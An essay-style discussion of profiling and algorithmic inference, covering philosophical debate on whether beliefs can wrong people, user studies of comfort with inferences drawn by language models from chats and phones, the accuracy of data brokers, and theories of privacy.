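Brown's complaint was practical, since the picture gave a false idea of the film and an accurate picture would have fixed that. Some members also resented the suggestion that they choose films by the colour of the cast. Neither accurate pictures nor proof that the suggestion was correct would remove that resentment. An Austrian man who sued his national postal service after it inferred that he sympathised with a political party also based his claim partly on the insult he felt.

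### Four causes of "algorithmic hate"

Smith and colleagues call such reactions "algorithmic hate", a term that covers anything from irritation to public protest, and trace them to four causes. First, people who don't know how a system works invent theories about it and get frustrated when these fail. Second, a system can harm people through what they get from it, as when a recommender never suggests a particular musician, or through how it portrays them. Third, its objectives may differ from theirs, as when a platform promotes upsetting posts because they attract comments. Fourth, people may be unable to control what it shows them.

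An explanation might have made Kayla, who said the algorithm confused her, feel better. It would help Shannon less, because she has a fair idea of why she sees ads for wrinkle cream. Her complaint is more about objectives and control, because she came to Facebook for other reasons and an advertiser used the visit to bring up her face. She might mind less if she could turn off such ads.

Smith and colleagues believe that algorithmic hate comes mainly from unintended results of design decisions, and recommend studies with real users, clearer explanations and better controls. That is sensible where the sorting is clumsy, but less so where the company intends what people object to. An advertiser who buys an audience of women over 40, for example, means to target them by age and sex. Following earlier research, Smith and colleagues also define algorithmic hate as a "biased assessment of an algorithm".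 This assumes that the assessment is unfair, though a house-hunter whom a landlord has excluded may be judging the algorithm correctly. They do recognise that people who don't know a system is harming them won't dislike it for that. Better explanations could therefore make more people angry, which would not be a fault in the explanations.

### Whether a belief can wrong someone

Design changes can address what a company does with a label, but defending the complaint that the judgement itself is an offence requires a moral argument. The most developed one comes from philosophers writing about what people believe of each other. In *Doxastic Wronging*, Basu and Schroeder (2018) argue that one person can wrong another simply by what she believes about him. ("Doxastic" means "relating to belief.") On their definition, the belief itself wrongs a particular person because of what she believes, not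 because of any act before or after it or its consequences.

Their main example is a man who has struggled with drink and been sober for eight months. At a reception he refuses every glass, but a guest spills wine on his sleeve. When he gets home his wife smells it, and he sees in her eyes that she thinks he has been drinking. He can see why she might think so, and it still hurts. The argument can be set out in steps:

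1. The wife owes an apology, and she owes it to him.
2. An apology for not asking him first would not satisfy him if she went on believing that he had been drinking.
3. An apology for letting the belief show would not satisfy him either.
4. The wrong lies in whatever a satisfactory apology would have to cover.
5. So the wrong lies in the belief.

They make the same point about racism. If someone crossed the street to avoid a Black man and later apologised, but still believed the man was dangerous, the apology would seem empty.

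The first step is open to doubt, because feeling hurt does not show that anyone owes an apology. Basu and Schroeder consider this objection. If a tornado destroys only one house in a street, its owner may feel wronged, but the tornado has not wronged him, since it had no control over its path. Perhaps people have no more control over their beliefs, which follow the evidence. Basu and Schroeder reply that philosophers have challenged both the claim that people lack control over their beliefs and the claim that they must control their beliefs to be answerable for them.

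Philosophers who hold that beliefs can wrong people also face the problem that a good justification usually means no wrong was done. Someone who breaks a lunch appointment because his father is dying owes no apology, so a belief that fits the evidence shouldn't call for one either. They answer that a belief needs more evidence when the moral stakes are higher. A wife would need more evidence to conclude that her husband is drinking than that he is biting his nails, and a damp sleeve isn't enough to conclude that he is drinking. On this view, every belief that wrongs someone is one its holder was not entitled to. *How can beliefs wrong* (2020) identifies the difficulty for any such account, which is that the wrongness of believing something seems to have no bearing on whether it is true.

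Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, admit that the example is intuitively appealing but reject the conclusion. Suppose the wife does not quite believe that her husband has been drinking, but her confidence rises from 10% to 80%. He would feel much the same as if she believed it, and might still expect an apology. Basu and Schroeder's answer, which raises the standard of evidence for belief, doesn't obviously cover this case. A higher standard makes sense for belief because belief has a threshold, but a degree of confidence has no threshold and should simply change with the evidence. If the husband's complaint is the same in both cases, a theory that explains only one has probably misidentified what causes it.

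*Belief, blame, and inquiry* (2023) answers that belief is special because forming one closes the question. At 80% confidence, the wife may still ask her husband what happened, but once she believes it she has stopped asking. This is a good reason to think belief is worse, but it doesn't explain why 80% confidence should hurt at all. Enoch and Spectre can explain that, since they accept that many things connected with a belief can wrong someone, including failing to hear his side, blaming him, or holding the attitude that made the conclusion come so easily.

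### Whether the argument reaches software

Another of Enoch and Spectre's examples closely resembles profiling. The only non-white guest at a smart party is asked for a drink by another guest, who takes him for a waiter because almost all the waiters are non-white. If nine of the ten non-white people in the room are waiters, the guess had a 90% chance of being right, compared with 39% for the imaginary store's "new parent" label. Most people would still think the non-white guest had cause to be offended, so a high chance of being right is not enough to justify treating someone as a typical member of a group.

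A store's software constantly makes guesses of this kind about shoppers, but that doesn't make it a wrongdoer. Whatever may be true of the latest chat assistants, a table of scores doesn't hold beliefs as a person does, and it can't control its contents. Basu's *A Tale of Two Doctrines* (2020) also grounds doxastic wronging, or wronging people by what one believes about them, in the role beliefs play in relationships between people. A husband can reasonably expect his wife to think well of him, but few shoppers expect that of a retailer, and it would be odd if they did.

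Scores raise the problem of confidence again. The Japanese bank's system gave customers who paid the housekeeping firm a score of about 0.45 for being busy dual-income parents. If only full belief can wrong a person, the bank wronged nobody by assigning that score. A company comes closer to believing something when it sets a cut-off, puts everyone above it under a label and treats the question as closed. Instagram does something like this when it moves an adult into a Teen Account, though she can appeal.

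Unlike a tornado, profiling software has an owner. People at a company decide which traits to infer, how much evidence is enough, what to call the result and what to do with it, and these decisions are actions. Enoch and Spectre's position therefore helps the offended user more than it first seems to. She can complain that Amazon chose to put remarks about customers' bodies in writing without showing that its software holds a low opinion of hers, just as a person can complain about an insulting sign without proving that whoever hung it meant it. The same sort of criticism applies to Facebook's affinity categories, Netflix's posters and forms that offer only two genders.

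This leaves out the user whose label is true, well supported by evidence, politely worded and never used. Basu and Schroeder's version of doxastic wronging gives her objection little support, because it counts only beliefs that lack enough evidence as wrongs. A bolder version, on which people can have a duty not to believe something even when the evidence justifies it, might support her, but it would still require someone to hold the belief. Few users are in her position, because a company has little reason to pay for a label it never means to use.

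## Does accuracy calm users or disturb them more?

More accurate profiling may remove some complaints and create others. Adults whom Reddit mistook for teenagers wanted it to guess their age correctly, while the women who reacted badly to Target's baby offers would have been happier if Target had not detected their pregnancies. Whether objections to profiling fade as the technology improves will depend on which effect is larger.

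An engineer might predict that they will fade. On this view people complain mainly because systems get them wrong, and a store that knew the crib was for Ana's sister would leave Ana with little to object to. A privacy campaigner might predict the opposite, because better models infer more of what people have kept to themselves and make fewer of the errors that let someone plausibly deny a label. One formula covers both predictions:

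unwelcome labels = N × [a × t + (1 − a) × f]

If false labels bother a user more often than true ones, raising the share of labels that are true reduces the number that bother her. But a better model may also infer more labels about her, and a larger share of the true ones may bother her because they concern more private matters.

### Inferences from people's own ChatGPT histories

The closest measurements of t and f come from Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable*, a study of what a large language model can infer from a person's chats. They recruited 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States and built a program that read part of each person's recent history. One OpenAI model extracted facts from the messages, and a stronger one drew conclusions that the messages did not state. The program produced about 411 inferences per person from about 208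 messages.

Participants rated 12 inferences each, except for one who rated 11. In each of six categories, such as identity, relationships and goals, they picked the inference that stood out most to them, and the program then added the one it scored as most sensitive of the rest. The 215 rated inferences were therefore probably more private and more striking than the thousands that nobody rated.

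Participants were mostly comfortable with the system's inferences, giving an average comfort rating of 3.97 on a scale from 1 to 5. In a questionnaire about their feelings afterwards, "interested" averaged 4.33 and "upset" 1.67. One participant compared the program to a journal because it had revealed patterns that were not obvious from the chats. But 14 of the 18 participants gave at least one inference a comfort rating of 1 or 2.

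Accuracy made a large difference:

| Participant's rating of accuracy | Inferences | Uncomfortable (rated 1 or 2 on comfort) | Share uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (4 or 5) | 166 | 15 | 9% |
| Neutral (3) | 15 | not published | |
| Inaccurate (1 or 2) | 34 | 22 | 65% |

The share in the last row is uncertain because Monteiro and colleagues do not say where "low accuracy" begins. If they counted neutral ratings as low, the share falls to 45% (22 of 49 inferences). Either way, participants were at least five times as likely to be uncomfortable with an inference they thought wrong as with one they thought right.

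That only partly supports the engineer, because accurate inferences were so much more common that they still made up 15 of the 37 uncomfortable cases. Pew's much larger survey of Facebook users had similar results.

Excluding neutral ratings, people were uncomfortable with 37 of 200 inferences. If all 200 had been accurate and 9% had still bothered people, that number would have been 18. By this rough estimate, perfect accuracy would halve the number of unwelcome inferences if nothing else changed. The gain would disappear if the system also made twice as many inferences, or if it inferred things private enough to double the 9%.

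The mistakes that bothered participants were often about why something was in the chat. One person had pasted in a job description, and the program took a detail from it as a fact about the applicant. Another had asked for something once, and the program inferred a habit. Accurate inferences also bothered some people. One participant called an inference about legal records and gender identity "a little bit of a violation" in the current political climate, and a researcher did not want the program to infer the details of unpublished work.

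These figures come from a small group unusually familiar with AI. Participants rated their familiarity at 4.3 out of 5 on average, 15 of them used language models every day, and all were willing to upload their chats to a research website. People who would refuse might react quite differently to the same inferences. The 215 ratings came from only 18 people, so one or two irritable participants could account for many of the uncomfortable ones. Even if the ratings were independent, the 65% would have an error range of about 48% to 79%, and the real uncertainty is greater. The study used a stand-in program, so it cannot show what ChatGPT itself infers.

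### The same question on 465 phones

In a larger test, described in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) paid 465 American adults to install an app that read their contacts, calendar, current location and ten of their photos. The app chose the photos most likely to reveal something, for example by favouring folders with names like "private". Language models then made five inferences about each person, with instructions to speculate about sensitive matters such as politics, illness and relationships. Some inferences were very specific. One person learned that the app had correctly inferred their attention disorder and the drug they took for it.

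In a study by Radway and colleagues, participants' comfort with inferences rose with accuracy, though the correlation was weak (0.263). Participants were somewhat or very comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. The researchers had thought people might find accurate inferences creepy and be relieved by mistakes, as some earlier research suggested.

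Accuracy and comfort were only weakly correlated, so an inference could be accurate and still bother people. Participants called 48.8% of roughly 2,325 inferences fully accurate and 17.8% extremely inaccurate. The reported percentages imply that they felt neutral or uncomfortable about roughly 390 of the accurate inferences and 300 of the extremely inaccurate ones. When people were uncomfortable with an accurate inference, 65% of their explanations mentioned that the subject was sensitive or private. People who were comfortable often said that the fact was no secret, or that anybody could find it on LinkedIn.

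t therefore varies considerably. It was 9% in Monteiro and colleagues' study and up to 34% in this one, where the app was designed to look for private matters. Part of the gap exists because the 34% includes neutral ratings. The rest probably reflects the difference between what people type into ChatGPT and what they keep on their phones, though the two groups of participants also differed.

Users welcomed some mistakes. Wrong guesses about income were the most common error, making up a third of the inaccuracies. One person whose income the app had overestimated wrote, "I would like to have high income and have people think that." Another, whose income was also overestimated, worried about what the tax authorities or a burglar would do with the mistake. Both were thinking about who might believe the label and what would follow, rather than reacting to accuracy as such.

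Accuracy also had a delayed effect that the comfort ratings don't measure. Participants said they were less willing after using the app than before to give a social media company access to their photos, contacts, calendar and location. Willingness fell most among people who had found the inferences both accurate and uncomfortable. A correct guess, unlike a wrong one, teaches users what their phones can reveal, so they may be calm about the inference and still refuse the next app that asks for their photos.

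About half of the eligible people approached declined, so those who took part may be more relaxed about privacy than average, though they scored about the same as participants in earlier studies on a standard test of privacy concern. They had also just read a lot about privacy and may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Their answers describe intentions, and the researchers did not check their phones later to see whether they followed through.

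### Surprise, intrusion and usefulness

In Monteiro and colleagues' data, participants' discomfort with an inference was related to how surprising it was as well as how intrusive. The 82 inferences they rated lowest for both intrusiveness and surprise had an average comfort of 4.82. The 12 they found intrusive but had expected averaged 3.17, and the 23 that were both intrusive and surprising averaged 1.74. Surprise and intrusiveness each predicted lower comfort in a statistical model that included both.

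Surprise changed what people objected to. A participant whom the program described as possibly isolated said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She had not foreseen that her messages could lead to that inference, though she did not dispute it or regret anything she had written. Fifteen of the 18 participants raised a similar concern, and many also asked what else a system might infer or how long it would keep the result.

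A company could reduce surprise without inferring any less by telling people in advance what it can conclude and from which messages. Public familiarity might do the same over time. Warshaw, Taft and Woodruff (2016), in *Intuitions, analytics, and killing ants*, interviewed 21 American adults with a high school education and found that few believed companies could make the deeply personal inferences that were already routine. People who have since watched a chatbot guess their job from a question about spreadsheets will be harder to surprise. They would be more comfortable as a result, but not obviously better treated.

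Accurate inferences also bothered people when they seemed irrelevant. Participants thought 23 of the 166 accurate inferences were not worth the system having, and 17 of the 18 participants described at least one such case. One used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no reason for it to remember anything about family or feelings. Another agreed that an inference about how she planned things was correct but could not see why the system would need it. These complaints are about usefulness, so a more accurate model would not address them, but one that was more selective about what it inferred or remembered might.

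Advertising research has found similarly mixed results. According to *Sensitive Inferences in Targeted Advertising*, an article in a Northwestern University law journal, people are sometimes more comfortable with adverts on topics relevant to them and sometimes less. Their comfort with targeting in places such as grocery stores, gyms and bathrooms is consistently low. People probably feel differently about an advert for hiking boots than about one for debt counselling, even when both are accurate.

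### Who uses the inference

Monteiro and colleagues also asked how participants would feel about three uses of each inference. The AI company might use it to improve later conversations, advertisers might use it to choose adverts, or an outside tool might use it when acting for the user, for example in drafting an email. The average comfort ratings, again out of 5, were:

| Who would use the inference, and why | All inferences | About interests | About relationships |
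|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 4.17 | 3.11 |
| Advertisers, to choose adverts | 2.58 | 2.89 | 2.09 |
| Outside tools, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.61 | 2.03 |

Participants were more comfortable with the AI company using an inference about their relationships (3.11) than with advertisers using one about their interests (2.89). Who used the inference seems to have mattered more than what it was about. Even the nine people most concerned about privacy gave the AI company an average comfort rating of 3.56. Several reasoned that they had chosen to deal with that company and got something in return, but had no such arrangement with anyone else.

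Each question paired a recipient with a purpose, so the results don't show whether people distrust advertisers or dislike advertising. This is becoming a practical problem because OpenAI now shows adverts based on the context of a conversation. A user might be happy for OpenAI to infer that she is planning a wedding to give her better answers, but not to choose her adverts. None of the three questions covered that case. About half the participants also found "third-party tools" too abstract to separate from advertisers, so the lowest row is the least reliable.

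When the researchers considered the ratings together, accuracy did not significantly predict comfort with any of the three uses. Usefulness predicted comfort with the AI company but had no effect on comfort with advertisers. Intrusiveness lowered comfort with all three. Accuracy may still matter indirectly, since participants tended to find accurate inferences more useful, and a sample this small could easily miss a modest effect. But the result gives advertisers little reason to expect that more accurate inferences will make people more comfortable. An advertiser who correctly infers that somebody is struggling to manage her time can use that to sell to her, and several participants worried about this kind of pressure.

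### Whether users can judge accuracy

Both studies counted an inference as accurate if the user said it was. Users' judgment is a weaker test for personality and mood than for plain facts such as having children, and one in six of the inferences that Monteiro and colleagues' participants rated was about their psychological traits.

*Dice in the Black Box* (Springer, Hollis and Whittaker, 2017) shows that people can find a system accurate even when its output is essentially random. Participants wrote about three events that had recently affected them, while an "E-meter" beside the text box supposedly judged how positive or negative the writing was. The needle actually moved at random, with a slight drift in one direction, each time they typed a word of more than four letters. Twelve people tried it, four of them while the researchers were still adjusting the design. Their median rating was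 5 on a scale from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate), and nearly twice as many called the meter accurate as called it inaccurate.

Some users tested the meter. One typed "father" and "trust", saw the needle rise and concluded that the program associated these words with good things. Another explained the meter's mistakes by saying, "I did not give it enough to work with." Three wrote as though the meter could detect their real feelings even when their words didn't express them.

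Chance may explain part of the result. A needle that drifts steadily up or down has about an even chance of matching a person whose week was mostly good or mostly bad, so several people may have seen a correct reading. The researchers also acknowledge that the sample was tiny. But psychologists have long known that people accept descriptions that could fit anyone. In 1948 Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality sketch, which each believed was written about them, and on average they rated its accuracy 4.26 out of 5.

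People may defer to a system even when it does analyse them. *Can an Algorithm Know the "Real You"?* (Warshaw, Matthews and colleagues, 2015) describes a study in which volunteers saw profiles of their personality and values. The 18 participants, from a Californian business, used an iPad app that analysed their Facebook posts or tweets (Good Times, *You Are What You Post*). They found the profiles "creepily accurate" and disliked sharing them in many situations. They could edit the profiles, but felt unqualified to change much because they trusted the algorithm as an expert. One said, "At the end of the day, that's who the system says I am." Some of that trust may have been deserved, since the system was not random, but people hesitated to edit even descriptions they disagreed with.

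Users may also judge an accurate inference false because they dislike it, as someone might who hates being told that she is lonely. If so, discomfort causes some of the judgements of error, and the gap between 9% and 65% overstates how far better models would reduce discomfort. Neither of the 2026 studies can rule this out, because both asked about accuracy and comfort in the same sitting.

Companies can calm people more easily with vague, flattering labels than with accurate profiles. Most customers will think a label such as "values close friendships" is accurate, and few will mind it. A precise label is more useful to the company, but it is more likely to be wrong in some detail and more likely to touch on something private. Customers who approve of the labels they see on a settings page may do so because the labels are vague.

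### How accurate commercial profiles have been

Most people have had no chance to react to a consistently accurate profile, because commercial profiles have contained so many errors. Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery*, tested audiences sold by 19 data brokers, companies that compile profiles of people they have no dealings with. They matched the brokers' records of web browsers to members of an Australian survey panel, who had stated their age, gender and interests.

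When a broker labelled somebody a man aged 25 to 54, the label was right 24.4% of the time on average, while picking internet users at random would have found such a man 26.5% of the time. The label "male" was right 42.3% of the time, worse than a coin toss. These comparisons may make the brokers look worse than they were. For most of the age groups, the researchers could check only men up to 44, who are fewer and so harder to find by chance, and they took their figure for chance from the general population, whose mix of men and women may differ from the panel's. Shared computers explain some of the errors, since the "male" label was right for 51.4% of people in households without children and 37.2% in households with them.

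Labels for interests looked much more accurate. They were right for 87.4% of people labelled as interested in sports, 82.1% for fitness and 72.8% for travel. But 67%, 48% and 56% of all Australians, respectively, had these interests, and the definitions were generous. For example, anyone who wanted to travel at least once counted as interested in travel. A user who checks such a list will agree with most of it, but she can learn very little from that about how well the broker knows her.

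Facebook's lists of interests contained more mistakes. NC State's *New Study Reveals Why Facebook Ads Can Miss Target* summarises work by Sabir, Lafontaine and Das (2022), who opened 14 new accounts, controlled everything the accounts did and recorded which interests Facebook assigned. A third of those interests (33.22%) were wrong or irrelevant. Scrolling through a page could be enough to create an interest, and Facebook did not seem to distinguish a post praising green cheese from one condemning it. The 146 real users the researchers then surveyed rejected 29.3% of the interests assigned to them, close to the 27% of users in Pew's survey who called their lists inaccurate.

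*Overprofiling Analysis on Major Internet Players* (Caravaca, González-Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) covered Google, Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn. More than 150 people scored 45,310 interests that the companies had assigned them, and fewer than half were relevant. A simple method that gave each person 25 general interests based on their most visited websites did better than any of the four companies.

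Caravaca and colleagues also compared the lists with the adverts that people received on the three social networks. The adverts drew on relevant interests more often than irrelevant ones. The companies apparently rank the interests without showing users the ranking, so a user who inspects her list sees a less accurate profile than the one they use to choose her adverts. She may laugh at the errors and conclude that Facebook hardly knows her, even though it uses those labels less often than the accurate ones.

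Errors are more common for some groups than others. A later project tested 15 data brokers in five field tests and found that better-off people were more likely to have a profile and to have an accurate one, according to a summary by Sapiezynski (2024). *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage*, by Kaplan, Mislove and Sapiezynski, found that one broker had no record or the wrong age for about half of Hispanic voters and a third of white voters in North Carolina. If false labels bother people more than true ones do, profiling has disproportionately bothered poorer people and minorities. Fixing this would mean collecting more data about them, which some would not consider worthwhile.

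Language models are changing these numbers. Radway and colleagues compare their 48.8% of fully accurate inferences with the data brokers' 24.4%, and conclude that their app did better than the traditional advertising industry. They are probably right, but the comparison is loose, because the brokers had to identify one particular group, a quarter of the population, while the app could choose what to say about each person, such as that they were a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income. A better sign of progress is that the app correctly named illnesses and religions from a few photos and a calendar, using open models that were already two years old. Companies with newer models and far more data should do considerably better, though it is unclear how many of their customers will see the results.

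### An experiment that would separate the causes

In all of this evidence, the effects of an inference's accuracy, surprise, sensitivity and recipient are hard to separate. An inference about an illness is likely to be more private and more surprising than one about a hobby, and people who dislike it may be more likely to call it wrong. Researchers could separate these effects by randomly varying each factor.

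Researchers might recruit 600 people, including some who rarely use AI, and ask them about a hundred checkable facts, such as their income, religion, diagnoses and pets. A month later, the same people would let a chat assistant analyse their history and then read 16 inferences presented as the assistant's. The researchers would actually have written these from the survey answers, randomly choosing whether each was true or false. For example, "You have a long-term illness" would go to some people who have one and some who don't. The researchers would then know which labels were true without asking people the labels had just upset.

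The other causes would vary independently. Half the labels would concern matters that a separate panel had rated as private. Half the participants would first see what kinds of things an assistant can infer and how. This should lower their surprise, but the researchers would also have to measure surprise because they cannot assign it directly. Each label would come with two statements, one on whether it would stay with the assistant's maker or go to another company, and one on whether it would be used to improve answers or select adverts. This would show whether people object to the recipient or to the purpose, which Monteiro and colleagues could not determine. With 600 people rating 16 labels each, each of the 32 combinations would receive about 300 ratings.

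If the engineer is right, people will be more comfortable with true labels than with false ones, whatever the subject and whoever receives the label. If the campaigner is right, the difference will shrink or reverse for private matters that go to another company. The existing studies suggest that accuracy helps a good deal for ordinary facts that stay with the assistant and very little for secrets that reach an advertiser. That guess could easily be wrong, since neither of the 2026 studies randomly varied accuracy, subject or recipient.

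The experiment would need an ethics committee's approval because it involves deceiving people about matters they may find painful. The researchers would have to explain the deception at the end of the session and leave out labels that could do real harm if false, such as a recent miscarriage. The results would therefore understate how bad the worst mistakes are. Personality labels need a different method, since no survey can establish whether somebody is "resilient". The researchers could show each person some inferences drawn from a stranger's chats and count how many she accepts as true of herself.

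Repeating the study with the same people six months later would be worthwhile. By then they would know what the assistant can infer, so if the private labels still made them uncomfortable, surprise could not be the reason.

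## Is inferring a trait an intrusion on privacy?

People's comfort with an inference does not determine whether a company had the right to make it. Target's pregnant customers could hardly object to an inference the company had hidden from them, and a guess can upset someone the company has not wronged. Judging such cases depends on what a right to privacy protects and whether anyone can violate it merely by reasoning from records they already hold, and philosophers disagree about both.

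### Control, access and context

Many philosophers understand privacy as control over who learns what about you. On this view, the store takes some of that control from Ana when it works out that she has had a baby. Others understand privacy as limited access, so Ana's privacy depends on how much people find out about her, regardless of who decides.

These theories disagree about whether someone who gains the power to look but doesn't use it violates privacy. In *The Right to Privacy* (1975), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a neighbour who invents an X-ray device that can see through walls. The householder can no longer stop him from seeing in by closing the front door, so a control theorist seems bound to say that he violates the householder's right just by having the device. Thomson thought he doesn't violate it until he points the device at the house. Lundgren (2021), in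 *How We Can Make Sense of Control-Based Intuitions for Limited Access Conceptions*, notes that control theories remain among the most popular despite such counterexamples. Some control theorists, including Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2021) in *Privacy Rights, and Why Negative Control Is Not a Dead End*, have answered with a more precise definition of control.

A store with years of purchase records and a suitable model is in much the same position as the neighbour. On a simple control theory, it has already reduced Ana's privacy, but on an access theory it does not do so until it runs the model, and perhaps not until somebody reads the result.

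Nissenbaum, who co-wrote the defence of obfuscation, bases her theory of contextual integrity on norms rather than on control or access. On this theory, people keep their privacy when information about them flows by the norms of the setting it came from. As Rumbold and Wilson (2018) summarise in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, those norms depend on the type of information, the roles of the subject, sender and recipient, and the terms on which the information passes between them. For example, a doctor who learns from a patient that she is pregnant may tell a midwife but not the patient's employer. The theory fits Monteiro and colleagues' finding that participants were much less comfortable with advertisers using an inference than with the AI company using it.

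Contextual integrity is hard to apply to inferences because nobody sends them. Ana gave the store her orders under the ordinary norms of shopping, since it needs them to deliver the goods and handle returns. The store then inferred a fact about her family that she had never told it. One could argue that the norms of shopping let a store know what people buy but nothing about their families, so the inference breaks them. One could also argue that the norms allow it, because shopkeepers have always drawn conclusions about their customers. There may be no settled norm yet for a language model that reads three years of orders. In that case, contextual integrity helps frame the dispute but doesn't resolve it.

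Thomson doubted that there is a distinct right to privacy. She argued that each supposed violation of privacy violates some more basic right, usually over property or one's own person, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* explains. Someone who breaks into a safe to look at a picture violates the owner's rights over the picture, and an eavesdropper violates a right not to be listened to. Many philosophers reject her view that privacy rights reduce to other rights, but a good number of them accept her claim that nobody violates a man's right to privacy by "simply knowing something about him". On that view, Ana cannot complain merely that the store knows about her baby. She has to show that it did something wrong in finding out, and comparing its own order records does not obviously interfere with her property or her person.

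### Samaritans Radar and what people give up by publishing

In 2014 Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline in Britain and Ireland, launched a web app called Radar. It monitored the public tweets of everyone a user followed on Twitter and alerted the user when a tweet, or a pattern of tweets, suggested that the writer "could be going through a tough time". Samaritans did not tell the writers or ask their permission. It said that the app used only public tweets, so privacy was "not an issue". Within a couple of days, members of the public had started a petition accusing Radar of sharing sensitive information about people's mental health. Samaritans permanently withdrew the app nine days after launching it.

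Thomson's theory supports the charity. She held that a man who leaves a picture where visitors can hardly avoid seeing it has waived his right that they not look at it, even if he was only careless. Rumbold and Wilson point out that by the same logic he would also waive any right over what visitors can infer from the picture, such as how happy he was at school. They reject this conclusion, and their own argument runs roughly as follows:

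1. A person has a right over a fact she has kept private until she waives it.
2. Waiving a right is something people do intentionally.
3. Someone who publishes one fact without realising that it reveals another does not intend to publish the other.
4. So she has not waived her right over the other fact.
5. So anyone who has reason to think she wants to keep that fact private infringes her right by working it out.

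They defend the second step with everyday examples. If an intimate email reaches the wrong person, the sender's mistake does not entitle that person to read it. A neighbour who has a garden key to water the flowers is not allowed to use the swimming pool.

Rumbold and Wilson illustrate inference with Annabel, a famous actress who hides a rare genetic disorder. To encourage donations to medical research, she posts her DNA online under her own name, not knowing that an expert could find the disorder in it. A researcher, Brian, finds it and tells the newspapers. Most people would agree that Brian wrongs her, but they may be reacting only to the publicity. Rumbold and Wilson therefore also imagine Sherlock Holmes meeting Annabel at a party and deducing the disorder from her stories. On their theory, he infringes her right to privacy by trying to work it out, even if he never tells anyone. Fewer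 people are likely to share that judgement.

They accept this consequence, and also that someone infringes their sister's right to privacy by inferring from her behaviour at dinner that she has lost her job. But they qualify the view. People often can't help drawing a conclusion, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Infringing a right is also not always wrong overall, so if the sister needs help, telling the family may be justified. And the duty covers only facts that one has reason to think the person wants to keep private. They would therefore allow researchers to look for signs of flu in tweets, since flu carries no stigma and people who tweet about their symptoms are fairly relaxed about it, but they think looking for suicidal thoughts would violate privacy.

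Radar's purpose complicates this last verdict. Some people who tweet about despair may half hope that a friend will notice. Rumbold and Wilson discuss someone who leaves a diary about suicidal thoughts where a loved one may find it, and concede that it may be indeterminate whether such a disclosure is intentional. Radar would have allowed for that ambiguity much better if it had alerted only friends the writer had chosen. Instead, anyone who followed her could use it, including someone who wished her harm.

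They also hold that the right does not cover judgements of character. Other people decide whether someone is wise or modest; it is not a fact she holds and may disclose. A company that infers from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant may infringe her right to privacy, but a company that concludes she is vain or lazy does not. Users who mainly object to being judged would need a different argument, such as the view that beliefs themselves can wrong people.

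### The case for reasoning freely

*Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (Mainz, 2022) defends the Inference Principle, which holds that someone who has obtained information legitimately can make any inference from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In Mainz's first example, Smith tells his friend Tom that he is on dialysis at home. Tom is a doctor and knows that people on dialysis have failing kidneys, which Smith does not realise and would not want him to know. Tom infers that Smith's kidneys are failing, and it is hard to see what he has done wrong.

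In another example, Jones keeps telling his neighbour Tim technical details about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data and finds that owners of this kind of truck very often vote Republican. He uses the model to infer, correctly, that Jones votes Republican, which Jones wanted to keep private. Mainz argues that Tim has not violated any right either, because Jones told him about the truck, the data were public, and Tim only combined the two.

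The reasoning resembles Robert Nozick's theory of justice, which holds that a distribution of wealth is just if it arose from a just starting point by just steps. Mainz asks where the wrong comes in if every step that leads to a conclusion is legitimate. A critic has to fault either how the company got the information or the act of reasoning from it.

Much of the dispute about profiling is about how companies get information, and the Inference Principle does not protect inferences from information obtained illegitimately. Mainz concedes that companies may have obtained much of their information this way. He also suggests that someone may be using deception if he asks for harmless facts because he knows what they reveal and knows that the other person doesn't. In that case, the principle would not protect him. By the same reasoning, a company that offered a quiz about sleeping habits to detect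 depression could not rely on the principle. Target's case is less clear, because it is debatable whether customers agreed to let the company link records of their purchases and search them for signs of pregnancy.

One objection to the view that the reasoning itself violates privacy is that it implies thoughts can violate rights. Holmes only thinks, and most philosophers hold that thoughts alone don't violate anyone's rights. Mainz adds that even someone who believes thoughts can wrong people would struggle to explain how Tim wronged anyone, because a computer made the inference and Tim only read the answer.

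Mainz also disputes the claim that people can waive a right only intentionally. On some theories consent is an act of communication, so people can consent by accident if their behaviour communicates consent, just as someone who waves to a friend at an auction may accidentally make a bid. This is a fair reason to doubt the second step of Rumbold and Wilson's argument, but it doesn't fully establish the Inference Principle. The wave counts as a bid because everyone in the room knows what a raised hand means, whereas a woman who buys unscented lotion communicates nothing about pregnancy to anybody who lacks Target's model. He replies that many people now know that companies draw inferences from what they share online, but that is different from knowing which inferences the companies draw.

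His last objection is that a duty not to infer would be absurd in practice. If Tim already knew what pickup trucks reveal, he would have to look away when Jones drove home and cover his ears when Jones talked about the truck. If he lacked the logical skill to draw the conclusion, he would have to avoid logic courses. This is a good argument against a strong duty between neighbours, but it seems much weaker against a similar duty for companies. A store has to hire a statistician, gather examples and build a model to infer pregnancies, so it can avoid inferring them by doing nothing. Rumbold and Wilson could accept that people may think whatever occurs to them over dinner and still object to an organisation that sets out to discover what its customers are hiding.

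### Predicting what is in a safe

Munch argues in the dissertation *Don't Look* (2021) that statistical inferences can violate privacy, because they may not differ morally from more familiar kinds of snooping. Suppose that Bea keeps love letters in a locked safe. One neighbour X-rays the safe and concludes with 85% confidence that it contains letters. Another, without going near the safe, feeds Bea's age, purchases and car into a model and reaches the same conclusion with the same confidence. Nearly everyone would say that the X-ray violates Bea's privacy. According to Munch's symmetry argument, the prediction can violate it too.

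Predictions seem different because they rely on evidence about other people. If Bea's safe were empty, the X-ray would probably show that, but the model would still predict letters because it relies on what people like Bea usually keep. Statistical evidence can make a conclusion very probable, but philosophers doubt that it can justify believing the conclusion outright. Many people would also hesitate to convict a defendant on statistics alone.

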